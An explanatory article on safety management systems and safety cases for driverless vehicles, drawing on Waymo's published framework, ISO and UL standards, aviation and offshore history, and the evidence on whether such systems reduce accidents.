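# Safety management systems and safety cases for automated driving

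## What a safety management system and a safety case are

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle on a sustained basis. A company that puts an ADS on public roads has to manage the danger it creates and eventually convince others that it does so well enough. Two tools from older industries help with this. A safety management system (SMS) is a company-wide set of policies, roles and processes for managing safety risk over a product's whole life. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

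### A driverless ride-hailing service

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 and uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for levels 3 and above. At level 3, a person must stay ready to take over on request. At level 4, the ADS does all the steering, braking, watching and manoeuvre planning without a person on standby, and it also handles the fallback, bringing the car to a safe state when something goes wrong. A level 4 ADS does this only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developers designed it for, while a level 5 ADS has no such limit. An ODD might consist of the surface streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, in any weather short of snow.

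The running example here is a level 4 ride-hailing service with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo runs one, and its safety staff have described their approach in unusual detail. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) presents a safety case that covers the whole service, not just the automated driving system (ADS). The service includes dispatching, rider support, roadside assistance, and remote staff who can give the ADS information and direction but do not drive the car. The paper's reason for this scope is that Waymo operates a fleet, so a thorough assessment has to cover the whole service. This scope also brings in dangers to the rider that faultless driving would not prevent, such as a stranger getting into the car.

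### From a hazard to an unreasonable risk

In engineering, harm usually means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains once safety measures are in place. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues define "unreasonable" in terms of "valid societal moral concepts", following ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

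That phrase is imprecise, and it makes safety a matter of degree, which is not how most people use the word. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary and legal dictionaries tend to define safety in absolute terms, as being "out of harm's way". They argue that an absolute standard cannot work for automated vehicles, because developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road and a car cautious enough to avoid all risk would provide much less of the mobility it is meant for. The United Nations and European Union rules they review do offer a benchmark, under which risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

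A sensor blind spot shows how the terms connect. Suppose a car's sensors leave a narrow strip uncovered, low down along its right side. Favarò and colleagues give blind spots as an example of an architectural hazard, one that comes from design choices such as the type and placement of sensors. By itself the strip hurts nobody. Harm takes a chain of events, which Nolte and colleagues trace for a car that fails to brake near a pedestrian, and the same chain fits here:

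- A rider has just got out and is crouching in the strip to pick up a dropped phone. Engineers call this exposure: the car is in a situation where the hazard can matter.
- The ADS has no sign of anyone there and pulls away, which is the hazardous behaviour.
- The rider does not get clear in time. Controllability is the chance that somebody averts the harm at this point.
- A wheel runs over the rider's hand. How bad the injury is gives the severity.

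Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody is in the strip 20 times in a million departures. In half of those cases, no other sensor detects the person and the car moves off, and one time in ten the person then fails to get clear. The expected number of injuries is 20 × 1/2 × 1/10, or one per million departures. If the developer adds a short-range sensor that covers the strip and misses a person one time in fifty, the expected number drops to one per 50 million departures. The sensor reduces the probability component of the residual risk but leaves the severity unchanged.

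To judge whether the risk is low enough, the developer needs an acceptance criterion, a stated condition that represents an acceptable level of risk. If the criterion is at most one such injury per 20 million departures, the new sensor may miss a person no more than one time in twenty. A validation target is the value the developer uses to argue that the criterion is met. In this example it could be 59 staged trials in a row without a miss, which supports a miss rate below one in twenty with 95% confidence (provided the trials resemble real departures and the other three numbers are right). Testing cannot settle whether one in 20 million is the right limit, because that is a judgement about what society will accept.

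The multiplication also assumes that the new sensor's misses are independent of the old sensors' misses, but mud from a wet kerb could cover old and new sensors alike. The vocabulary of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines dependent failures as those whose probability of occurring together is not the product of their separate probabilities. Controllability also needs care when there is no driver, because ISO 26262 bases it on the timely reactions of people, who can include passengers and passers-by. Whether an evasive move by the ADS itself should count was still under discussion when Favarò and colleagues wrote.

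### The safety management system

A safety management system (SMS) is an organization's standing arrangement for noticing a problem like the strip, deciding who will fix it, checking that the fix worked, and making sure the next vehicle design does not repeat it. *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (Wichner, Wishart and colleagues, 2024) describes an SMS as a "formal, leader-sponsored, organization-wide framework" for safety risk at every stage of a product's life. (Wichner works at Waymo.) Most versions in transport share four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

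Wichner and colleagues trace the SMS to discussions in the 1970s, when industrial technology was growing so complex that regulators could no longer keep up by writing and checking detailed rules. An SMS moved part of the accountability to the companies. Disasters added public pressure. After the gas release at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the chemical industry set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which produced a management framework for the whole industry. The International Maritime Organization adopted its safety management code in 1993 and made it mandatory in 1998. In aviation, the industry people tend to associate with the SMS, the International Civil Aviation Organization published its first safety management manual only in 2006, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its first guidance for airlines the same year.

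The FAA introduced an SMS requirement for the larger airlines in 2015 but did not extend it to certain aircraft manufacturers until 2024. Airlines fly aircraft that other companies build, whereas a driverless ride-hailing company develops the ADS and also runs the fleet, the depots and the support desk. An SMS borrowed from an airline would therefore cover only part of what it does.

### The safety case

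A company can run an SMS for years without anyone outside knowing whether it works. Regulators began to require companies to show that it does, usually after people had died. Britain's 1984 regulations required safety cases from manufacturers using certain dangerous substances, following accidents at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy. The best-known example is Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform destroyed on 6 July 1988 by an explosion and fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that regulation should oblige the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations.

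The regulations followed in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, assessed the cases. According to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995), an operator had to demonstrate that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk to personnel from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an installation without a case that HSE had accepted.

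The common definition of a safety case in automated driving comes from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Under it, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the system's safety in a particular application and environment. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) quotes a narrower definition from ISO 26262, which is an argument that the safety requirements for an item are complete and that the evidence satisfies them. The application and environment matter because a car can meet every requirement on its list and still be unsafe in a city its designers never considered.

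The parts of a safety case are a claim (some writers say goal), an argument and evidence. For the uncovered strip they might run as follows:

- Claim: the risk that a car injures a person beside it while pulling away is acceptably low.
- Argument: short-range sensors cover the whole strip, the ADS holds the car still while anyone is in it, and a self-check stops the car from leaving with a dirty or dead sensor.
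- Evidence: a survey of sensor coverage on production cars, the results of staged trials with adult and child dummies, and records of the self-check from the fleet.

Readers need the argument to judge whether evidence such as test results supports the claim. The argument also needs that evidence, since without it the argument only describes what the designers intended. A full safety case places many such claims under a single top-level claim. Waymo's top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk from its driverless service.

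### Four standards

If the short-range sensor goes dead, engineers call it a fault. If every sensor works as built and the strip is still uncovered, the shortcoming is in the specification or in what the equipment can do. Different standards cover these two kinds of problem.

- ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems; the 2018 edition is current, and a draft of its next Part 8 went to ballot on 14 October 2026.
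- ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from shortcomings without a fault, and ISO had a revision at the working-draft stage in July 2026.
- UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), now in its third edition, covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision.
- ISO/TS 5083, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of level 3 and 4 systems, from design to operation, and is already due for revision.

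*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a 2026 SAE conference paper, treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as their complement. That seems right on scope, but ISO/TS 5083 exempts any ADS that was in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, so it does not cover the older driverless services. Favarò and colleagues warn against matching each type of hazard to one standard, because an electronic malfunction can cause bad driving and an analysis of shortcomings can change which sensors the designers pick.

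### Showing that the processes add up

An ADS developer already has many safety processes by the time anyone proposes a safety case. Waymo published an overview of its testing methods and internal governance in 2020, and the 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues is largely about fitting that framework into the form of a safety case.

North Sea operators had been in a similar position. HSE commissioned researchers at Aberdeen University to interview managers at 21 companies, many of which had an SMS before the regulations. The regulations added a requirement to demonstrate to a regulator that the system was adequate, which led companies to review their arrangements and set them in a clearer framework. Nine of the 21 acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their SMS, while most of the others gave more credit to the Cullen report. This split is rough because it relies on managers'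 own accounts of why their companies changed, given two or three years into the new rules. Many managers also found the process unduly bureaucratic, and HSE estimated that compliance cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995.

Another difficulty for an ADS developer is that its processes come from different fields. Wichner and colleagues observe that specialists in car manufacture may know little about machine learning or running a transport service, and that specialists in transport may know little about automotive engineering. They may not even mean the same thing by "safety". Cieslik and colleagues report that manufacturers struggle to choose which practices from the many white papers, standards and regulations fit their existing SMS.

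Several of these processes deal with the strip beside the car. The sensor engineers map the sensor's coverage of it on a clean vehicle, the fault analysts work out what happens if the sensor loses power, the test team runs its trials on a dry track, and the depot washes the cars every night. Even if every group follows its own procedure, a car can still pull away from a kerb on a wet day with mud over the lens, because each group assumed that another was dealing with dirt. To show that the service as a whole is safe, the developer has to find the assumptions that each group makes about the others' work and check that they hold.

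## Setting up the safety management system

A safety management system has to assign responsibility for problems that involve several departments, such as dirt on a sensor. A developer of automated driving systems can start from aviation's four-component design or from a newer five-element design by members of an SAE committee, who compared safety frameworks from many industries and concluded that aviation's leaves out too much.

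### What a developer does under the aviation model

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme affiliated with SAE, adapted aviation's four components (policy, risk management, assurance and promotion) for companies that test and evaluate level 4 and 5 vehicles. AVSC (2021) published the result as an information report, which offers a voluntary approach that companies can add to their test operations. In *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026) divided the four components into 12 parts, using guidance from aviation, nuclear energy, and oil and gas, and then looked for those parts in hospitals. Most of the parts carry over easily to a driverless ride-hailing service.

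The safety policy sets out the company's safety objectives and who is accountable for safety. In it, the ride-hailing company names the executive who can stop the fleet and specifies who resolves disagreements between the engineers and the depot about washing. If a contractor runs the depot, the policy also has to specify whether the contractor works within the company's SMS or needs its own. The aviation model includes emergency planning in safety policy, so the policy also covers what remote staff, roadside crews and managers do in the first hour after a crash.

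In risk management, engineers estimate the risk from a hazard, such as the uncovered strip beside the car, and choose a measure to reduce it, such as an extra short-range sensor. De Bell and colleagues expect a company to have more than one formal way of finding hazards, such as audits and incident reports. The person who hoses down the cars sees mud every wet evening that an analyst at a desk could easily miss. AVSC (2023) added guidance on the risks that come from planned and unplanned changes to a vehicle's design or operation. A redesigned bumper that tilts the sensor would be a planned change, while a depot that starts washing cars every other night instead of nightly, without announcing it, would be an unplanned change and probably harder to catch.

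Once the sensor and its self-check are in place, assurance means checking whether they work. The company tracks a few measures, investigates incidents and makes sure someone completes the resulting fixes on time. If the self-check stops hardly any cars during a wet month, either the cars are clean or the check misses mud, and someone has to inspect cars returning to the depot to find out which. In July 2023, AVSC issued a best practice on this kind of continuous monitoring after deployment.

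Promotion covers training, communication and a culture in which people report problems openly. While a company still tests with people behind the wheel, its test drivers are the obvious group to train. SAE International (2020) added AVSC's advice on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers to its guidance on prototype testing, and reclassified that guidance as a recommended practice. In a driverless service, promotion might mean that a depot cleaner knows why a particular lens matters and can report a dirty car without getting a colleague into trouble.

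### Five elements instead of four

Wichner and colleagues produced the broader design, published as a preprint in 2024 and then as a journal article, *Developing a Safety Management System for the Automated Vehicle Industry* (2025). They gathered frameworks from about a dozen fields, including nuclear power, chemicals, pipelines, shipping and rail, and combined their tables of contents into one catalogue of about 1,700 elements. They took an element's appearance in many frameworks as a sign of importance, and its appearance under many names (such as "control of documents" and "documented information") as a sign of confusion. They then sorted the elements into a hierarchy, following the rules that categories should not overlap or leave gaps and that items on the same level should be equally general. They report that this took a lot of trial and error.

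The comparison is a good way to find what a new industry might forget. It is a weaker guide to what prevents accidents, because it used no accident data and framework writers borrow from one another. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, notes that Australia's workplace safety standards drew heavily on British and European ones and mirrored ISO's quality-management series. The number of frameworks that include an element therefore doesn't show how many industries learned its value independently.

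The five elements are these:

- Safety culture management. Leaders set out how they expect people to behave, help them do it, use surveys and audits to see whether they do, and correct what gets in the way.
- Safety planning. The company turns its policy and objectives into budgets, schedules, training, records and a list of the legal requirements it has to meet.
- Safety governance. Leaders direct the whole system through committees, reports of concerns from staff, audits, performance data and control of contractors.
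- Safety risk management. Besides analysing the design for hazards, the company prepares for emergencies, investigates events, manages change and asks front-line staff whether its analyses match the work as they do it.
- Safety life-cycle management. Safe practices apply to engineering, manufacturing, operations and the disposal of old vehicles, including maintenance, remote assistance and dealings with police and fire crews.

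The five-element proposal makes safety culture a separate element because Wichner and colleagues found that most frameworks endorse safety culture but give no method for managing it. The FAA's regulation on SMSs does not mention safety culture, although the agency promotes it elsewhere. The nuclear and chemical industries have defined the traits of a healthy culture in detail. The five-element proposal does not yet do so for automated driving, so it gives developers a cycle for managing culture but no description of the culture to aim for.

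Wichner and colleagues move safety assurance, a top-level component in aviation, down a level into a broader component they call governance. They reason that items on one level should be equally general, and that checking is only one of several ways in which leaders keep control of safety, alongside convening committees, hearing concerns and holding contractors to their obligations. They rejected the name "oversight" because people associate it with government inspectors. Their proposal also defines assurance more narrowly than many existing frameworks, which include performance monitoring and the management of change. In the proposal, assurance consists of inspections, self-assessments and audits, and the safety case is one of its products.

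This could change more than the organization chart. An auditor who finds that a depot skips washes in wet weather would report to a committee that can hold back a deployment. But the people who check the system now report to the people who direct it. To limit this danger, the proposal calls for external audits and for safety specialists on the committees who are independent of engineering, product development and operations, which should help.

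Some of the other placements look more arbitrary. Wichner and colleagues criticize AVSC for putting the safety reporting system under policy, arguing that finding hazards is a core function of risk management, yet they put concern reporting under governance. Either placement can work for a developer as long as someone reads the reports.

Interface management, a function within governance, is probably the most useful addition for dealing with mud on the sensor. It is a repeatable process for the places where one department's activities, goals or incentives depend on another's. The SAE task force that proposed it drew on research on organizational accidents and on its members' own observation of departments that did not talk to each other. In the sensor example, the test team would state that its results assume a clean lens, and someone at the depot would agree to provide one or say that the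 depot cannot.

### How much of the service to cover

The main reason to use the aviation model is that it is already widely known. By 2024, every transport agency within the US Department of Transportation had adopted an SMS rule based on some variation of the same four components, and the European and United Nations requirements for automated vehicles follow the model closely. A developer that organizes its manual under those components therefore gives authorities a familiar structure.

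The familiar headings leave out the rest of aviation law. Wichner and colleagues point out that an airline's SMS builds on thousands of regulations about records, training, parts tracing and operational control, nearly all from a single federal agency. US road law is divided between federal, state and local authorities and is still developing, so a ride-hailing company that copies only the SMS lacks that regulatory foundation. It may have no rules on how to qualify a remote assistant, how often to inspect a depot or what to do with hazardous materials in a scrapped car. The broader proposal puts all of these inside the SMS.

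Airlines have found the basic model too narrow. The audit standard of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which many carriers use, adds the management of contractors, security, incidents and change. Airlines wanted these additions even though they also have detailed regulations, which is a fairly strong argument for a broader system.

AVSC's report is narrower still. It covers testing and evaluation, but a company carrying paying passengers in driverless vehicles has duties that a test programme does not. Wichner and colleagues call the report a valid starting point and suggest that the aviation model could serve as the minimum for regulation and certification, alongside their own design as an advanced version. A developer could keep the four headings and place the missing functions under them. Remote assistance, for example, needs an owner and a procedure, but it matters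 little whether these appear under "risk management" or "life-cycle management".

The SAE task force intended its five elements to become a recommended practice, which would give developers and their auditors an agreed text. AVSC's guidance on test drivers had already become one, and the task force meant to build on AVSC's SMS report in the same way. SAE's catalogue showed no such document in early December 2026, although SAE International had published *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a standard that Wichner and colleagues had listed as "in preparation". For now, a company that adopts the five elements is following a published proposal that may still change.

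### Boeing and the missing manufacturers

Wichner and colleagues base their main argument for an SMS that covers the whole value chain, from engineering to disposal, on aviation's experience. The FAA's 2015 SMS requirement for airlines did not apply to Boeing, which designs and builds many of the aircraft that airlines fly. Boeing committed to an SMS in 2019, after the two crashes of its 737 MAX. Congress ordered the FAA in 2020 to extend the requirement to manufacturers, and the FAA's final rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), took effect on 28 May 2024.

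On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, while climbing through 14,830 feet about six minutes out of Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that Boeing's voluntary safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the accident, had lacked formal Federal Aviation Administration oversight and had not identified and reduced risks in advance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the safety plan had been in place for only two years when Boeing built the aircraft and that the company was still developing it.

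Wichner and colleagues ask whether Boeing would have done better if the FAA had required an SMS from manufacturers at the outset. Nobody can know, but the NTSB found that Boeing already had an SMS when the accident happened. The accident shows that an SMS that is voluntary, new and free of outside oversight can fail to catch a factory's repeated mistakes in removing and refitting parts. That supports extending the system to manufacturers, but it also suggests that doing so achieves little until the system works. In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB recommended an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, with the findings going into the SMS and its integration with quality management. This fits the proposal's emphasis on culture.

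Aviation's 2024 rule does not cover companies that hold approval only to produce parts, although five aerospace trade associations now publish a voluntary standard, *Implementing a Safety Management System in Design, Manufacturing and Maintenance Organizations* (2025). An ADS developer can have the same gap with its suppliers. If a supplier changes the coating on a sensor lens and mud sticks to the new coating, the developer's SMS will catch the problem only if someone at the supplier has to report the change and someone at the developer has to assess it.

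### Whether an SMS reduces accidents

The figures that advocates quote are mixed. Wichner and colleagues cite IATA data in which airline accidents between 2015 and 2023 were 44% below those between 2005 and 2014, which they describe as the years before SMS implementation. They also cite the US chemical industry, whose process safety incidents fell from 282 in 2011 to 189 in 2022. However, they report that safety events in US public transit rose by almost a third, from 389 reportable events per 100 million vehicle miles in 2012 to 512 in 2021.

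None of these comparisons isolates the SMS. Airlines also bought newer aircraft and improved their training over those years, and accidents might have kept falling anyway. Suppose that the yearly number of accidents had dropped by a steady 5% from 2005 to 2023, with no change of pace when the SMS arrived. The total for 2015 to 2023 would still come out 45% below the total for 2005 to 2014, partly because the later period is a year shorter. A fall of 44% is therefore what one would expect from an old trend that simply continued. (The pandemic also grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020.)

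Using 2015 as the dividing line is also doubtful. The US rule dates from that year, but IATA's figures cover airlines worldwide, some of which had an SMS much earlier. Thomas records that Australia had required all its scheduled airlines to have one since 2009.

The transit figures are also weak evidence against the SMS. They start in 2012, a year after the Department of Transportation asked its agencies to build SMS principles into their oversight, so they don't provide a clean baseline. Wichner and colleagues suspect that conflicting terminology hampered transit agencies, because an agency that runs both subways and commuter trains has to satisfy two federal regulators with different SMS rules. They may be right, but they don't test this explanation, and it would be inconsistent to credit the SMS for a fall in accidents but attribute a rise to conflicting terminology.

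Better evidence requires a comparison group. Thomas searched for such evidence and found 2,009 articles, of which 37 were relevant. Only 14 of those concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, and the rest dealt with injuries at work. Three of the 37 studies came from aviation, two from shipping and none from rail. Nearly half relied entirely on people's own reports of how safe their organization was. The only randomized trial did not measure safety outcomes.

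Thomas still concluded that an SMS does appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but the support for this is thin. Several of the studies with objective data linked certified systems or particular components to fewer accidents, mostly minor ones at work. The components differed between studies. In one construction study they were incident investigation, audits, subcontractor management and safety incentives, while in a study of US manufacturing they were hazard identification, the tracking of controls and health promotion. Only four studies had objective data on catastrophes. In one, scores on a standard audit of the SMS did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous substances. In another, everyday safety performance had no real relationship to major accidents. De Bell and colleagues later cited the review as showing improvement in aviation, marine and rail, but its five transport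 studies are not enough to support that.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would overstate the standard's effect. The researchers therefore matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. They estimated that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%. For example, if cases fell from 100 to 90 at uncertified workplaces, a 20% effect would mean that they fell from 100 to 72 at certified ones. Managers who seek certification may also make other improvements at the same time, and matching cannot fully rule this out.

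Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed US manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one step passes quickly to the next. Driverless ride-hailing is also complex and tightly coupled, which makes the finding relevant to ADS developers. But the study looked at injuries to factory workers, and the main concern with an ADS is harm to passengers and other people on the road. If everyday safety is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophes, as the study in Thomas's review suggests, the 20% may not carry over to serious crashes.

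How well an organization runs its SMS seems to matter a great deal. Dutch hospitals introduced certified systems in a 2008–2012 national programme that aimed to halve adverse events and potentially preventable deaths. De Bell and colleagues report that some aspects of patient safety improved, but that hospitals varied widely in what they implemented and what they achieved. Airlines also have trouble, despite their long experience. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) began a *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* after several of its recent investigations found significant problems in how operators implemented and used theirs.

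A well-run SMS probably reduces routine injuries and may reduce serious accidents, but no study in these reviews covers an ADS developer.

### Paperwork and changing risks

Critics say that an SMS creates a lot of administration for little gain in safety. Wichner and colleagues quote a reply by Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, who told operators to forget the term and consider that the contents of a working SMS are "the very things a professionally run aviation provider should be doing". This is a persuasive defence of the activities, since a ride-hailing company that does not investigate its collisions is badly run, whatever it calls its system. It is less persuasive as a defence of the accompanying manuals, forms and audits, which are what people tend to complain about.

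Bieder makes a more serious criticism in a 2023 history of the aviation SMS, which Wichner and colleagues also quote. Bieder thinks the system can help find major, fairly stable problems but that "all the dynamic aspects and contingencies go through the SMS net". An ADS developer has more reason than most to worry about this because its software changes often and its service area grows, so a hazard analysis may no longer match the car within months.

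The five-element proposal includes functions that address change directly. Change risk management is meant to trigger a new assessment when a product, a regulation or a company goal changes. Staff reports can reveal conditions that do not show up in the data, and workforce involvement tests whether procedures describe what people actually do. These functions are reasonable in principle, but Wichner and colleagues present no evidence that companies with them catch changing risks more often. Each function also adds to the administration that the other critics dislike. Thomas warns that SMSs tend to accumulate components and rarely lose any, which may draw attention away from the parts that matter most, and nobody has established which parts those are.

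A company that already has a quality or information-security system can usually extend its existing training and document control to cover safety instead of building them again, which reduces the work somewhat. Wichner and colleagues do not settle which elements a company should set up first or how it would know that they work well enough. Thomas offers a partial guide by observing that some elements need no trial to justify them, since nobody can prevent a repeat of an accident without finding out what caused it. A small developer could reasonably begin with investigation, a way for staff to report problems and a named person responsible for each boundary between departments, then add the rest as the service grows. The FAA's 2024 rule similarly lets the SMS scale with the organization and excuses certain single-pilot operators from some of the requirements.

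## Choosing the methods and acceptance criteria that qualify a release

Under an SMS, a company can name an executive with the power to hold back a fleet, but that executive still needs a way to judge whether each release is ready. A release is a specific configuration of software, hardware and vehicle that the company proposes for a specific deployment. For each release, the company chooses qualification methods, which are repeatable ways of producing evidence about it, and sets an acceptance criterion for each method. These methods, the company's safety principles and its rules on who decides make up its safety framework.

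### Waymo's three layers

Waymo (2020) first described its framework in public when its cars had covered more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, only 74,000 of them without a human driver. It sorted its methods by three layers of technology:

- Hardware means the base vehicle, the brakes and steering, the sensors and the computers. Engineers can write precise requirements for these parts and test against them. One requirement is backup braking and steering, because nobody is there to press the pedal if the first system fails.
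- Behaviour means the software that drives. Other road users can do endlessly many things, so engineers cannot write a requirement for each. Waymo uses hazard analysis, tests in chosen scenarios and simulated deployments instead.
- Operations covers remote assistance, cooperation with emergency services, and the processes for resolving safety problems before and after new software goes on the road.

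A simulated deployment estimates how a release would have performed with nobody at the wheel. Waymo can replay old driving records with the new software, or it can let the new software drive with a trained operator on board and simulate only what would have happened after the operator took over. The second method is slower but more credible, because the software actually drives nearly all the time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses it to count both actual contacts and those the simulation predicted would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. Counting only actual contacts would have made the software look safer than it was, since operators tend to take over when a situation is becoming dangerous.

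In a 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues renamed the hardware layer "architecture" and the operations layer "in-service operations". The layers overlap, so one hazard can call for measures in all of them. For mud on a sensor, the architectural measure is a lens cleaner, the behavioural one is to keep the car stationary when the view is poor, and the operational one is to wash the cars. Methods also overlap. Driving on public roads is realistic but slow and expensive, while simulation is fast but needs road and track tests to show that it matches reality, so Waymo does not rely on any single method.

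### The twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) turns this framework into twelve acceptance criteria for level 4 systems and proposes them to the rest of the industry as a minimum set. The journal version, published under the same title in January 2026 (Favaro, 2026), keeps the same twelve. Some criteria concern how the ADS performs, and others concern whether the company has carried out a process properly. The 2025 paper names system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as process criteria. For the other eight, the last column below gives a classification based on their wording.

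| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Layers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the causes of each hazard, and have added and verified safety measures where the risk exceeds its target | All three | Process |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack through each known weakness would be, and whether staff have dealt with the serious ones | Architecture | Mainly process |
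| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and how much risk comes from those that have not | All three | Process |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and likely injuries in conflicts that others start, against a reference driver | Behaviour | Performance |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, real and simulated, against a human benchmark | Behaviour | Performance |
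| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, against target rates | Behaviour | Performance |
| 7. Rules of the road | Whether engineers have turned traffic law into testable requirements, and how well the ADS complies | Behaviour | Mainly performance |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Driving close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria | Behaviour | Performance |
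| 9. High-severity assessment | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could injure people badly, the rate at which new ones turn up, and how the ADS does in them | Behaviour | Both |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have resolved every bug in scope, after rating each by the worst plausible harm | Architecture, behaviour | Mainly process |
| 11. Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and resolved, on time, each risk that stays above "very low" | All three | Process |
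| 12. Field safety | Whether staff watching the fleet find new risks and act on them, if necessary by suspending the service | All three | Process |

Process and performance criteria can each be quantitative or qualitative. The share of planned analyses that engineers have finished is a quantitative measure of process, while the criterion on vulnerable road users relies on a qualitative judgement of performance. Process criteria are weaker evidence in one respect, because a team can finish an analysis and still get it wrong. But they are the only evidence available for some risks, such as cyberattacks, because no company wants to wait for enough attacks to calculate a rate.

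The performance criteria cover only driving behaviour. In-service operations appear only in the four process criteria, so problems such as a dirty lens or a stranger in the back seat affect the release decision mainly through checks on whether staff did their analyses, tested their requirements and monitored the fleet. Waymo also reviews operational readiness and incident management, which should help, but those reviews are separate from the twelve criteria.

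Waymo does not combine the results into one score. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others and that a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. New criteria serve as background information before they count in the decision. Each established criterion later forms the top of a branch of the safety case.

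### Collision avoidance testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the fourth criterion in enough detail to show how a qualification method works. The tests cover emergencies that someone else causes, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck into the path of the car. No driver could avoid every such collision, so Waymo needs a standard for how many the ADS ought to avoid.

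The standard is a simulated driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". NIEON is never drunk and never looks at a phone. No human driver is like this, since everybody looks away from the road at times. Its response time is a straight-line function of how quickly the surprise unfolds:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to when it has fully developed, so NIEON reacts faster to an abrupt swerve than to a slow drift. Kusano and colleagues took this response-time model from a separate 2022 paper by Engström and colleagues, who fitted it to data on human drivers with their eyes on the road. Waymo makes the standard stricter by lowering the intercept, and it uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 13.4 metres a second,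 so an intercept 0.2 seconds lower would give NIEON another 2.7 metres to brake. The paper does not give the intercepts.

Once NIEON reacts, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. A person would have to choose without knowing the outcomes, so this method makes the standard a little harder to beat.

Engineers choose the scenarios by working through combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts and checking the list against crash databases, recordings of human near-crashes and Waymo's own driving. For the service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, they started from their library for suburban Phoenix and looked for what a dense city adds. Waymo's cars had met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there, and crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs, so the engineers added scenarios in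 which someone breaks out of a crowd. To check that the scenarios can be used to distinguish a good driver from a slightly worse one, they run NIEON with several response times and add scenarios to any group in which the slower versions do not collide significantly more often.

The ADS software then drives through all the scenarios in simulation, mostly with sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track. Before each launch, staff stage about 70 of the scenarios on the track and check that the simulator predicts at least as many collisions as actually happen. This check works only with soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, so it does not directly test the simulator on conflicts between vehicles, which made up 52% of the scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix.

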